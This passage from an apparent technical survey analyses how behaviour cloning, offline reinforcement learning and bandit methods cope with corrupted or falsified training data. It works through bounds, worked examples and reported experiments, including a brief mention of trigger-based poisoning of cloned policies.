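To keep training stable, they clip the weights to the range [0.001, C], with C = 2. Their bound limits how much the learned policy's log-loss on clean data can exceed that of the best available policy. It contains sampling error proportional to C, the discriminator's average error multiplied by (1 + C)², and a bias from the clipping. The true weight of a good run can be as high as 1/(1 − ε), so the bias from the upper limit is guaranteed to vanish only if C ≥ 1/(1 − ε). With C = 2, this condition holds only for ε ≤ 0.5.

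A larger C removes the bias but raises the other terms by the amounts in the table. The last column gives the clipping bias at C = 2, as a share of the largest possible loss on a run, when good and bad runs never look alike.

| ε (share of runs) | C needed | Runs needed, relative to clean data | Factor on discriminator error | Bias if C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.6 | 5.1 | 0 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
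| 60% | 2.5 | 6.3 | 12 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 5 | 25 | 36 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 121 | 0.8 |

So ε enters the bound through C. The last column overstates the harm from clipping. When good and bad runs never look alike, clipping lowers the weight of every good run by the same factor, so the best-fitting policy hardly changes. Clipping does more harm when the true weights of the good runs differ, because it then changes their weights relative to one another.

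The size of the reference set doesn't appear in the bound either. It matters through the discriminator's error, which the theorem takes as given.

Pandian and Baheri tested the method on four simulated robots, with ε from 20% to 100% and a reference set of 20% of the expert trajectories. They added noise to actions or states, shuffled the order of later states, or reversed the sign of positive rewards. Weighted cloning kept more than 80% of its clean performance up to ε = 60%. They fit the retained performance of plain cloning with the line 1 − 0.8ε, which gives 68% at ε = 40%, but also report that it falls below 50% at about that point.

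The results at ε = 100% are the most puzzling. For noisy actions on the HalfCheetah robot, Pandian and Baheri report a return above 10,000 for weighted cloning and about 2,500 for plain cloning, a gap that weighting alone can hardly explain. At this corruption rate the main dataset contains no clean runs, so the theorem's assumptions fail and there is nothing good for the weights to select. A perfect discriminator would give every run the minimum weight of 0.001. Equal weights don't change which policy minimises the loss, so weighted cloning should do about as well as plain cloning.

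They compare their method with plain cloning of the poisoned data and with two offline reinforcement learning algorithms, but not with cloning the reference set alone, so their experiments can't show whether the poisoned data added anything. Li and colleagues do include that comparison, which is the one that matters to someone who already has clean runs.

### Learning without a reference set

Some methods need no verified runs. Sasaki and Yamashina's 2021 method, as described by Yue and colleagues, trains in rounds and weights each recorded action by how likely the previous round's policies are to take it. Most of the runs must be good, or each round reinforces the bad behaviour. Median-of-means cloning, which replaces the average loss with a median of group averages, also needs no verified runs, but it treats corruption as affecting individual state-action pairs rather than whole runs.

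A more general approach treats each policy as a probability distribution over whole trajectories and looks for the policy whose distribution is closest to the data. The usual measure of closeness is the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions with densities p and q:

D² = ½ ∫ (√p − √q)² = 1 − ∫ √(pq).

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

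Contamination can move the data only a limited distance from the expert. If p is the density of clean runs and m = (1 − ε)p + εq is the mixture, then m is never below (1 − ε)p. Hence ∫ √(pm) is at least √(1 − ε), and

D²(p, m) ≤ 1 − √(1 − ε) ≤ ε.

At ε = 0.2, the distance is at most 0.106 for any q, including a distribution of falsified runs that no policy could have produced. *Rho-estimators revisited* (Baraud and Birgé, 2016) uses the convexity of the Hellinger distance to treat contamination in a similar way within a general theory of robust estimators.

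The link from this distance to reward comes from Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* They consider total rewards between 0 and R, and prove that if the expert is deterministic (it always takes the same action in the same state), then

suboptimality ≤ 8R × D².

Their own statement has 4R because they define D² without the factor ½, which Sriraman and colleagues include.

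The horizon H doesn't appear in this inequality because the proof counts whole runs. If the learned policy would choose the same action as the expert at every state in the expert's run, it earns the same reward, so the suboptimality is at most R times the probability of at least one disagreement. That probability is the same if the states come from the learned policy's run instead. A deterministic expert would never produce a run in which the learned policy departs from it, so the full probability of such runs counts towards D². If the expert randomises, small differences between the two policies' action probabilities can be harder to detect, and the bound is then of the order of R√(D²), plus a smaller term.

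The theorem also converts Pandian and Baheri's bound on log-loss into a bound on reward. When the candidate policies include a nearly exact copy of the expert, the suboptimality is at most about 4R times the excess log-loss, so the bound is informative only if the excess is below 0.25. Suppose every candidate gives each action a probability of at least 0.0001. A 100-step run can then have a loss of up to 921, and at C = 2 and 95% confidence, one of the sampling terms alone takes about 2 billion runs to fall below 0.25. The guarantee is therefore uninformative at realistic sample sizes, whatever ε is.

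### What a robust estimator could achieve

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study imitation under misspecification in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. In their problem, none of the candidate policies matches the expert exactly, and the learner should do nearly as well as the closest one. They use Baraud and Birgé's ρ-estimator, which compares candidates in pairs. For each recorded run, it takes the ratio x of the probabilities that two candidates give to the run, and converts it into a score

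τ(x) = (√(1/x) − 1) / (√(1/x) + 1),

which always lies between −1 and 1. The estimator picks the candidate that does best against its toughest rival. The building's own dynamics cancel out of the ratio, so the learner doesn't need to know them. By contrast, the earlier tournament based on total variation distance can't be used for imitation without that knowledge.

An example adapted from one of their constructions shows why limited scores help. Suppose 1% of the runs are false, and all of these involve parcels with damaged labels, which appear in no other runs. Candidate A handles ordinary parcels perfectly but gives each false action a probability of 1/100. Candidate B reproduces the false runs exactly but takes a wrong first turn with 20% of ordinary parcels. A false run of 100 steps adds 460 to A's log-loss, an average of 4.6 per run over the whole dataset, while B's mistakes add an average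 of only 0.22. The 1% contamination therefore makes cloning pick B and lose a fifth of the deliveries. Under the ρ-estimator, a false run counts against A by at most 1, while each ordinary run counts in A's favour by 0.056. The estimator therefore picks A until the false runs exceed about 5% of the data.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the ρ-estimator's squared distance from the data is at most 68 times that of the best candidate, plus an error that vanishes with more runs. They don't discuss contamination, but the underlying theorem allows the data to follow any distribution. The following bound is a derivation from their result and that of Foster and colleagues, not a published theorem. If the expert is among the candidates, it lies within ε of the contaminated data. The learned policy is then within a constant times ε of the data, and hence also of the expert. With unlimited data, the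 suboptimality is of the order of

- Rε for a deterministic expert
- R√ε for an expert that randomises.

At ε = 1%, these are 1% and 10% of the reward range before constants. With constants included, the bound in the deterministic case is about 342Rε, which is less than R only when ε is below 0.3%. The derivation therefore shows how the loss scales with ε and H, but it gives no useful guarantee for a dataset with 20% bad runs. The bound is even further from being useful for per-action noise, which corrupts most long runs.

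The result for randomising experts may also be too pessimistic. Total variation distance, unlike Hellinger distance, bounds the suboptimality by R times the distance for any expert. A learner that knew the dynamics could therefore use the tournament and get a loss of order Rε whether or not the expert randomises. *Une alternative robuste au maximum de vraisemblance* (2017) also gives an example in which the ρ-estimator finds the right parameter, with an error that shrinks as 1/n, whenever ε is below one half. The error vanishes even though the Hellinger distance between the data and the model stays above zero, so a bound that includes this distance can stay above zero when the error does not.

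The greater obstacle is computation, because the ρ-estimator needs a search over pairs of policies with a score that multiplies probabilities across all H steps of a run. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that methods that add up a loss for each step, as cloning does, can have a squared distance on the order of H times the best candidate's. Their worst case involves an exponentially small misspecification, so it doesn't show how such methods behave at a contamination rate of 1%. They also show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can avoid most of this dependence on H, even for a fairly simple class of policies.

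The search takes little computation when the list of candidates is short. Comparing K policies on n runs of H steps takes on the order of K²nH operations, or about 10 million for ten policies and 1,000 runs of 100 steps. One could train several policies in different ways and use the ρ-estimator to choose among them, though the chosen policy can be no better than the best one on the list.

Without extra information, no method can improve on the order Rε in the worst case, as a version of the earlier disguise argument shows. Suppose a quarter of all parcels have red labels, and the operator always turns the same way with them, but the learner doesn't know which way. At ε = 0.2, the operator's red-label runs make up 0.8 × 25% = 20% of the data. An adversary can fill the corrupted 20% with red-label runs that turn the opposite way. Left and right turns are then equally common, so any learner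 gets at least half of the red-label parcels wrong for one of the two possible operators. The loss is at least 12.5% of all deliveries, or Rε/(2(1 − ε)) in general. A single verified red-label run would remove this loss by showing which way the operator turns.

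## Demonstration sets in which single steps are falsified

When errors are scattered across steps, separating good runs from bad ones doesn't help, because even a low error rate per step affects most long runs. Liu and colleagues therefore ignore the grouping into runs and treat the dataset as N separate state-action pairs. In their model, an adversary can replace any fraction ε of the expert's pairs with arbitrary values. This is both strong contamination and recorded corruption, counted per pair.

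### Cloning from the median batch

Robust Behavior Cloning (RBC) builds on median of means, an older way to estimate a single quantity. Median of means splits the data at random into batches of size b, averages each batch, and takes the median of the averages. For the faulty instrument described earlier, the true value is 0 and 5% of readings are 100. With batches of six, about 74% of the batches contain no faulty reading, and the median of the batch averages is about 0.19, compared with a plain average of 5.

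The ordinary median does better here, at 0.066, but it estimates the mean only when the data are symmetric, and losses in cloning are not. A decent policy has a small loss on most pairs and a large loss on a few, and the estimate has to reflect those few. Larger batches bring the median of the batch averages closer to the true mean, but they are also more likely to contain a false pair.

RBC settles this by requiring b ≤ 1/(3ε). Each false pair spoils at most one batch, so εN false pairs spoil at most a fraction εb of the N/b batches, which is at most a third. With 60,000 pairs and ε = 0.1, batches of 3 give 20,000 batches, of which at most 6,000 contain a false pair. At least 70% are therefore clean, so the median lies within the range of the clean batches. The user needs to know an upper limit on ε before choosing b. With ε = 0.1 and batches of 10, only about 35% of the batches are clean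 and the guarantee no longer holds.

RBC then looks for the policy that solves

min over π, max over π′ of median_j [ℓ_j(π) − ℓ_j(π′)],

where ℓ_j(π) is the average log-loss of π on batch j. Each candidate π faces the rival π′ that beats it by the most on the median batch. If π makes many mistakes, the expert's own policy is such a rival. Taking differences also cancels out much of the variation between easy and hard batches.

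Solving this exactly is impractical for neural networks, so Liu and colleagues use a heuristic that starts from two random policies, π and π′. Each iteration reshuffles the pairs into new batches, computes the loss difference on each, and finds the batch with the median difference. It then adjusts π to lower the difference on that batch and π′ to raise it. In the experiments, they trained on squared error rather than the log-loss they analyse, and used several batches near the median at each step to save time.

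### Reading the guarantee

The theorem assumes a finite list Π of candidate policies that includes the expert's. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, it states that with high probability the suboptimality is at most of the order of

(1 − γ)⁻² √(log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ).

Here γ is the discount factor, so 1/(1 − γ) serves as the horizon. |Π| is the number of candidate policies, N is the number of pairs, δ sets the probability that the bound fails, and τ is the value of the objective when training ends.

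Only the term log(|Π|/δ)/N fits the abstract's claim of "nearly the same error scaling and sample complexity guarantees" as cloning clean data. Liu and colleagues explain that τ contains a part of order 1/b, plus whatever the heuristic fails to minimise. Because b is at most 1/(3ε), 1/b is at least 3ε, and the bound has an error floor of order √ε. For a million candidates, 60,000 pairs and δ = 5%, log(|Π|/δ)/N is about 0.0003. At ε = 10%, 1/b is 0.33, more than a thousand times larger, and collecting more data doesn't reduce it.

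The stated range of ε is also too wide. The theorem allows any ε below 1/2, but its limit on batch size, b ≤ 1/(3ε), requires ε ≤ 1/3 because a batch must hold at least one pair. Above ε = 1/6, each batch can hold only one pair, so median of means becomes an ordinary median.

The first term may also be too optimistic, because it treats the pairs as independent. Foster and colleagues point out that the steps within a run depend on one another, so the error of a cloned policy generally falls with the number of runs. Suppose 0.1% of deliveries involve an unusual parcel that affects every step. Among 60,000 independent pairs, some would almost certainly involve such a parcel. If the pairs instead come from 600 runs of 100 steps each, there is a 55% chance that none does.

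A more serious problem is that τ can be 0 even when the learned policy is wrong. Consider a candidate that copies a deterministic operator everywhere except at one kind of junction, which accounts for 10% of the records. In batches of 3, about 73% contain no such junction, and on those the candidate and the operator have the same loss. The median difference is therefore 0, even without corruption and however much data there is. If these two are the only candidates, RBC may return either one, with τ = 0. The theorem would then imply that the learned policy gets arbitrarily close to the expert as N grows, although it may be wrong on 10% of the records.

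So the theorem fails if τ is exactly the final value of the objective. The error in the proof is that it multiplies the log-likelihood of one batch by N/b and then moves that factor outside an expectation, which in effect treats three pairs as being as informative as all 60,000. The bound holds in this example if 1/b is added separately. Liu and colleagues also suggest using a small final value to certify that the policy is accurate, but that doesn't work. The heuristic is another reason for caution, because a poorly trained rival π′ also makes the final value small.

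A weaker guarantee, derived here and not a published theorem, follows from the definition of RBC if the expert and all the candidates are deterministic. Suppose a candidate is wrong on a share p of the expert's records. In a large dataset, a share (1 − p)^b of the batches then contains none of its mistakes, and at most another third contain false pairs. If (1 − p)^b is below one sixth, more than half the batches are clean and contain a mistake, so the expert beats the candidate on the median batch. No rival can beat the expert in this way, because the expert's loss on every clean batch is zero. The exact solution must therefore have (1 − p)^b ≥ 1/6, so p is at most about 1.8/b, or 5.4ε when b = 1/(3ε).

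### How much loss is unavoidable

How much a given error rate per step reduces reward depends on what a mistake does to the rest of the run. A cloned policy has learned only from states that the expert visited. One wrong action can take it to an unfamiliar state, where it is more likely to make further mistakes, a problem called compounding error. In a 100-step run worth one point per step, a clone that errs on 0.1% of steps loses 0.1 points on average if each error forfeits only that step's reward, but about 4.9 if the first error forfeits all the reward from then on.

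In general, an error rate p along the expert's route can reduce the total reward by up to the order of RHp, where R is the largest total reward and H is the horizon. With a reward at every step, R = H and the loss grows as H². Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that a problem with only three states can reach this order. Liu and colleagues cite later work to argue that the quadratic dependence can't be improved without further interaction or knowledge of the dynamics. Foster and colleagues have since removed the extra factor of H for clean data, when the expert is deterministic and the policy uses the same parameters at every step. That improvement doesn't extend to falsified steps, as the following example shows.

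Suppose every delivery starts at a door with two unlabelled buttons. One opens the door and the other locks it for the rest of the run. The operator always presses the correct button. Each run has 100 steps and only one button press, so an adversary with ε = 1% can swap the recorded button in every run. The resulting log is identical to a clean log from a building where the other button opens the door. Later states don't distinguish the two buildings, because the door opens and the delivery continues in both. Any learner therefore presses the wrong button at least half the time in one of the two buildings and fails at least half of the deliveries there.

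If only 10% of deliveries pass through such a door, the adversary needs just 0.1% of the records and can still cause a loss of 5% of all deliveries. The unavoidable loss is thus at least

R × min(1, εH)/2.

For whole corrupted runs, the corresponding loss was of order Rε. The extra factor of H arises because an adversary limited only in the total number of steps it corrupts can corrupt the decisive step in many different runs.

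The table compares this lower bound with two upper bounds, all expressed as shares of the largest total reward, for H = 100 (equivalently, γ = 0.99). The values in the last column are calculated with the unstated constant set to 1 and τ = 3ε, and they exclude sampling error.

| ε (share of pairs) | Unavoidable loss | Exact RBC, deterministic policies | Published bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.54% | 55% |
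| 0.01% | 0.5% | 5.4% | over 100% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 54% | over 100% |
| 1% | 50% | over 100% | over 100% |

For deterministic policies, the lower bound and the derived upper bound are both proportional to ε and differ by a factor of about 11. The published bound grows with √ε because Liu and colleagues bound the average squared distance between the policies and then take the square root. When both policies are deterministic, the distance in each state is either 0 or 1, so squaring does not change it and the square root is unnecessary.

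The square root can also be avoided for experts that randomise. Chen and colleagues note a similar gap in general estimation, where tests based on Hellinger distance leave a squared error of order ε although ε² is attainable. Their tournament could be adapted to single steps by comparing how often the expert took certain actions with how often each candidate policy would take them in the recorded states. This requires no knowledge of the building's dynamics. Replacing one of the N pairs changes the difference between these frequencies by at most 2/N, so a share ε of false pairs changes it by at most 2ε. The average distance per state would then be of order ε. As with the tournament for whole distributions, the number of comparisons makes this impractical for large sets of policies.

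### Results on simulated robots

Liu and colleagues tested RBC on four simulated robots (Hopper, Walker2D, HalfCheetah and Ant), using already trained agents as the experts. Each action is a list of numbers between −1 and 1. To corrupt the demonstrations, they replaced the actions in a randomly chosen share of pairs, in one version with values at the limits of the range, −1 or 1, and in the other with uniformly random values.

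With 60,000 pairs and ε from 0 to 20%, RBC performed almost as well as cloning on clean data, while plain cloning of the corrupted data did far worse. Liu and colleagues also fixed ε at 15% and varied the dataset from 5,000 to 80,000 pairs. RBC stayed close to cloning on clean data at every size, but plain cloning of the corrupted data did not reach expert level even with more data.

Plain cloning fails because a policy trained on squared error learns the average recorded action. If 20% of the actions are false and equally likely to be −1 or 1, the average is 0.8 times the correct action, so the robot moves too weakly at every step even with unlimited data. The most common action is unchanged, however, and *ABC* (2022) proposes a method that looks for it. The paper's example uses whole random runs rather than single false steps. Adding 100 random runs to 200 expert runs of a Hopper robot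 left plain cloning with almost no reward, while the proposed method still performed well.

RBC also outperformed an earlier reweighting method from *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Sasaki and Yamashina, 2021). That method trains five policies per round on separate parts of the data and weights each action by its probability under the previous round's policies. If 80% of the recorded actions at a junction are "left" and 20% are "right", and the policies fit the data exactly, the learned ratio of left to right is 4 to 1 after one round, 16 to 1 after two, and 1,024 to 1 after five. However, if 60% of the actions at a junction are false, the learned policy chooses the false action 88% of the time after five rounds.

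Sasaki and Yamashina acknowledge this weakness and found that their method did worst when every noisy action was the same, zero. The method did well in their own tests, sometimes even with half the actions noisy. On a scale where random actions score 0 and the expert scores 1, a single cloned policy averaged 0.20 across four robots, an ensemble of five averaged 0.44, and the full method averaged 0.75. But the noisy actions in those tests were carried out during the demonstration, as in the model that Sriraman and colleagues later analysed. Liu and colleagues applied the method to corruption in the recorded data, which it wasn't designed for, so their comparison doesn't show which of the two methods is better for noisy demonstrators.

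RBC took between 2.4 and 4.2 times as long as clean cloning to reach 95% of the expert's performance. On Hopper, it took 368 seconds, compared with 88 for clean cloning. Liu and colleagues call the times comparable. The reweighting method trains 25 policies, so RBC needs fairly little computation by comparison.

RBC's near-expert performance at ε = 20% is far better than the worst case, in which even 1% corruption can halve the reward. The corruption in the experiments was much easier to handle because it fell evenly across all kinds of states. About 80% of the actions recorded in any region were therefore correct, and a neural network can infer the right action from similar states. In the button example, by contrast, every record of the one decisive action is false. Compounding error also seems to have been mild in the experiments, since cloning on clean data reached expert level with little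 data.

The experiments did not test corrupted states, false actions concentrated in particular situations, or corruption rates above 20%, all of which the theory allows. The list of hyperparameters omits the batch size, which matters because the theory permits only batches of one at ε = 20%.

### Methods for other patterns of false actions

Yu, Han and Tsang (2024), in *USN*, studied false actions that can depend on the state. They were motivated by the cost of hiring experts to label recorded images, for instance with the correct driving command at each moment. Amateurs are cheaper but may confuse "left" with "right" at an unclear intersection. A program trained on a few expert labels can fill in the rest, but its mistakes depend on what the image shows. Yu and colleagues report that existing imitation methods fell short of expert performance when some actions were false, especially when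 the errors depended on the state.

Neural networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a large loss early in training suggests a false label. Their method uses the policy's uncertainty to decide how many of the pairs with the largest losses to treat as suspect, then adds a training term that moves the policy away from the actions recorded in those pairs. In simple control tasks and Atari games, this improved plain cloning and several other imitation methods, with significant gains in up to 94% of comparisons. For methods other than plain cloning, it helped only when the noise was above a certain level. The method still needs most labels among similar cases to be correct, so it would not solve the button example.

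The false entries can also be repaired. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data, to restore noisy demonstrations before cloning them. Its baselines include plain cloning, an ensemble of cloned policies and the method of Sasaki and Yamashina. Repairing single steps is of little use when a whole demonstration shows the wrong task. In *Robust Behavior Cloning with Adversarial Demonstration Detection*, Hussein, Crowe and colleagues propose detecting and dropping such demonstrations, which requires the user to know how many demonstrations can be trusted.

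Methods that look for large losses can also miss deliberate attacks in which the recorded actions are correct. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) examines attacks that add a small visual mark to some images and leave the actions unchanged. The cloned policy learns to associate the mark with a particular action, which an attacker can later trigger by showing the mark. In a driving task, triggering acceleration may be harmless on a straight road but not in a sharp bend. The marked pairs fit a good policy well, so their losses need not be unusually large, and nothing obvious would make RBC avoid the batches that contain them.

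## Logged data with rewards: the loss no algorithm can avoid

To outperform the operator who produced a log, a learner has to judge actions that the operator rarely took, and a few false records can reverse such a judgement. Zhang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss can grow with the number of separate quantities the learner has to estimate. They also prove that no algorithm can handle both clean and corrupted logs well unless it knows which kind it has. Both results assume strong contamination of a share ε of the N logged transitions.

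The setting is a linear decision process, in which a known list of d features, φ(s, a), describes each pair of a state s and an action a. The expected reward and the probability of each next state s′ are linear in these features:

r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ and P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′).

The learner knows φ but not θ or μ, and a run can earn up to H.

In the simplest case, a table, each pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. Then d is the number of pairs, and θ lists their expected rewards. A delivery robot with ten places and ten actions in each has d = 100. When pairs share features, d can be much smaller than the number of pairs. If 20 features describe 10,000 pairs, d is 20, and a transition at one pair is also evidence about others.

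### Concentrating the corruption on one pair

Zhang and colleagues' first theorem gives a lower bound on the suboptimality of any algorithm, of order

dHε.

Suppose the robot's log has 10,000 transitions and ε = 1%, so the adversary may replace 100 of them. The transitions are divided among 100 pairs, so at least one pair has 100 or fewer. The adversary can falsify everything the log contains about that pair.

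Comparing two buildings shows the resulting loss. In both, the robot can reach any place within two moves, then repeat an action that keeps it there and collect that action's reward at every remaining step. One frequently logged action gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. A rarely logged action always gives 0 in the first building and 1 in the second. In the second building, the adversary changes all 100 logged rewards for the rare action to 0, so the log looks like a clean log from the first.

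A learner loses 0.5 per step in the second building if it chooses the frequent action, and 0.5 per step in the first if it chooses the rare one. If it chooses between them at random, it still loses at least 0.25 per step in one of the buildings, or about 24 points in a 100-step run.

For smaller ε, the rare action gives a reward with probability dε in the second building, and the frequent action gives one with probability dε/2 in both buildings. The rare pair has at most about N/d transitions, of which about (N/d) × dε = εN have a reward, so the adversary can again erase all of these rewards. The learner loses at least dε/4 per step in one of the buildings, and its total loss over the run is of order dHε.

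The published proof has a small gap. It targets the least-logged pair, which could be a move that the robot makes only once per run. Targeting the least-logged pair whose action keeps the robot in place closes the gap. Such pairs make up at least half of the total, so the bound falls by at most a factor of two.

The argument needs only a weak adversary, one that changes only rewards and knows how the log is distributed over the pairs but not the log itself. Even if the learner chooses that distribution in advance, some pair will have a share of at most 1/d. The argument also holds for Huber's mixture, in which the adversary can only add records. At ε = 1%, it can add as many false records about one pair as there are genuine records about that pair. Half the recorded rewards for the pair are then 1 and half are 0, whether the true reward is always 1 or always 0.

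The table shows what share of one pair's records an adversary who replaces transitions can falsify when the log covers all pairs evenly.

| Number of pairs, d | ε = 0.1% | ε = 1% | ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 100 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Collecting more data doesn't change these shares, because the amount of data the adversary can corrupt grows with the log. Uniform coverage is also the best case for the learner. If a pair makes up only 0.1% of the log, the adversary can control it completely at ε = 0.1%, however few pairs there are.

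When pairs share features, the adversary targets the direction in which the logged features vary least. Zhang and colleagues limit each feature vector to a length of at most 1, so the average squared sizes of the features along d perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. The average squared size is therefore at most 1/d in at least one direction.

### Why the dimension matters here

The error floor for estimating a normal mean doesn't grow with the number of coordinates. Each reading has a value for every coordinate, so if 5% of the readings are false, 95% of the values for each coordinate are still good. In the tabular setting, however, each transition is evidence about only one state-action pair, so the learner has d separate estimation problems, and the adversary decides how to divide the false records among them.

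The average error can still be small. In the example, the log is wrong about only one pair, which makes up 1% of the data, so predicted rewards are off by at most 0.01 on average over the log. That would be accurate enough for many prediction tasks, but a policy selects the action that looks best and may repeat it for the rest of the run, so one misjudged action can determine the whole result.

Zhang and colleagues left open whether imitation learning also has to depend on d. For deterministic experts, the error floors in the bounds for whole corrupted runs and for single falsified steps do not depend on d. The expert's behaviour produces the log, so situations that are rare in the log are also rare in the runs the learner has to match. In offline reinforcement learning, however, the best policy may depend on an action that the operator hardly ever took.

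A problem can also be easier than its number of features suggests. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* proves for several algorithms that s can replace d when only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions, even with fewer recorded runs than features. This doesn't help with a table, where every feature affects where the robot goes next, so s equals d.

The loss can be larger when rewards differ from step to step. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023) study executed corruption, in which an adversary alters rewards and next states during data collection. They measure the total corruption ζ over n runs and prove a lower bound of order dζ/n, which applies even if the learner knows ζ. With their conversion ε = ζ/(nH), this is again dHε, but they cap the total reward of a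 run at 1 instead of H, so the loss is H times greater relative to the largest possible reward. The adversary can concentrate on one pair at one step of the run, which may make up only 1/(dH) of the log. In the example of the door with two buttons, the one decisive press accounted for 1% of the records.

### When the learner doesn't know whether the log is clean

The second theorem applies even to a bandit problem, which has a single decision and no later states. Suppose the robot can take either the lift or the stairs, and the reward is 1 if the parcel arrives on time and 0 otherwise. Of 10,000 logged deliveries, 10% used the lift. The table gives two explanations for the same log, one with no corruption and one with ε = 5%.

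| | Deliveries | Observed mean | True mean if the log is clean | True mean if 5% is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Stairs | 9,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the corrupted case, only 250 of the 1,000 lift deliveries were on time. The adversary changed the entries for another 500 from late to on time. Those entries make up 5% of the whole log but half of the lift's share of it.

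An algorithm that does well on clean data has to choose the lift, because choosing the stairs loses 0.25 in reward per delivery if the log is clean. But if the log is corrupted, choosing the lift loses the same amount. A larger log with the same proportions doesn't change this.

In general, if the rare action makes up a share p of the log, the loss in this construction is ε/(2p). It reaches 0.5 at p = ε, where the adversary can make an action that never succeeds appear to always succeed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that for any ε up to 1/2, every algorithm whose loss on clean data goes to zero can lose at least 0.5 on some corrupted log, with probability at least 1/4. The loss doesn't shrink with ε because p can shrink as well.

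A learner that knows ε may be 5% can bound the error in each average, though it still can't tell which explanation is true. The lift's average could be wrong by 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, and the stairs' average by only 0.05/0.9, or about 0.06. The true mean is therefore at least 0.25 for the lift and at least 0.44 for the stairs. A cautious learner takes the stairs, which protects it against corruption but loses 0.25 if the log is clean. At ε = 0 there is no reason for this caution. By the theorem, a learner can't meet both standards without being told which one applies.

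This differs from estimating a single mean. *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) gives a general way to turn an estimator that needs a tight upper limit on ε into one that is about as accurate without it. But with logged data, the learner also has to know how accurate its estimate for each action is, and that accuracy depends on ε.

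The theorem still allows some guarantees for an unknown ε. With full coverage, Zhang and colleagues have an algorithm that doesn't need to know ε, provided that the regression method it relies on doesn't either. The lift example technically has full coverage, since both actions appear in the log. Its loss of 0.25 is consistent with the guarantee, which allows a loss of order ε divided by the rarest action's share, here 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. However, no algorithm can guarantee a small loss for an unknown ε when the rarest action's share is close to ε.

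### Limiting corruption for each action

Both theorems rely on the adversary's freedom to put all its false records in one place. Niss and Tewari (2020), in *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, remove that freedom. In their bandit problem, at every point in time, at most a share ε of the rewards observed for each action may be false. The adversary still knows all past and future rewards and can make the false values arbitrarily large.

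Under this cap, at most 50 of the lift's 1,000 records could be false at ε = 5%. An observed mean of 0.75 would then imply a true mean of at least 0.70, while the stairs' true mean could be at most 0.55. More generally, when rewards are 0 or 1, each action's average in a large log is within ε of its true mean, so choosing the action with the highest average loses at most 2ε in mean reward. This bound doesn't depend on the number of actions, and the learner doesn't need to know ε, so a cap on each action removes both of Zhang and colleagues' obstacles in this simple case.

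Some loss is unavoidable because contamination can make a worse action look as good as the best one. If two actions succeed with probabilities 0.60 and 0.55, an adversary at ε = 5% can make them look identical. *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* (2021) therefore assumes that the gap between the best action and the others is too large for contamination to erase.

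Niss and Tewari's algorithm learns by trying actions. It estimates each action's reward with a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values, and adds a bonus for actions it has tried few times. If ε is small compared with the gap in reward between the best two actions, the total loss over T trials with K actions is of order √(KT log T), the same order as with clean rewards.

They tested it with five actions, 1,000 trials and ratings from 0 to 10, where the best action averaged 9 and the others 8. False ratings at rates of 5% and 10% affected it only slightly, although their theorem covers only rates below 1% for these settings. Allowing for contamination when there was none also did little harm. But when all the false ratings came at the start, which violates the cap, every algorithm they tested did badly. For a fixed log, only each action's final share of false records matters,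 not the order of the records.

Such a cap is realistic for some causes of error, such as raters answering carelessly regardless of what they are rating. Niss and Tewari cite survey research in which 1% to 30% of responses are careless, most often 8% to 12%. Even with such raters, the cap holds only approximately for actions with few ratings. If each rating has a 10% chance of being false and 100 actions have 20 ratings each, about four of the actions will have five or more false ratings, which is at least 25%.

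*Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (2018) studies contamination that affects each action's rewards at the same rate. Under this condition, an adversary that sees all the data before choosing the false values is no harder to handle than one that sees none of it. If the adversary can also use the true values to choose which rewards to falsify, the result is worse by at most a factor of two. This suggests that concentrating contamination on particular actions does more harm than letting the adversary see the data.

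Click fraud is another of Niss and Tewari's examples. People who click on random advertisements to hide their interests spread false records across many actions, but malware that clicks on one company's advertisements concentrates them on one action, so a cap on total corruption is the safer assumption.

Faulty equipment can also concentrate errors. Niss and Tewari mention activity monitors that mistake vigorous arm movements for running. A monitor like this may be wrong nearly every time someone does a particular exercise and right the rest of the time. If the delivery robot's sensor fails only in the lift, and lift rides make up 1% of the log, then ε is 1% but every record of the lift is false. Someone who knows only that at most 1% of a log is false should treat any action with less than about 2% of the records as unreliable, because half or more of its records could be false.

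### Trying the actions again

A learner that can run new trials can also correct poor coverage. Suppose the robot makes 10,000 new deliveries, half by lift and half by stairs, and an adversary may again falsify 5% of the results, or 500. If the true means are 0.25 for the lift and 0.50 for the stairs, making the lift look as good as the stairs would take 1,250 false results, so the learner picks the stairs without knowing ε. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about their own example.

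This advantage disappears when there are many actions, because a robot that divides its trials equally among 100 actions again gives each only 1% of them. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues noted that the best lower bound then known for online learning, where the learner collects its own data, was of order Hε, with no factor d. Ye, He and colleagues have since proved, in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024), that the total loss over all runs can be of order HdC, where C limits the total corruption at each step of the run. If C/T is treated as ε over T runs, the average loss per run can be of order dHε, so the factor d appears online too.

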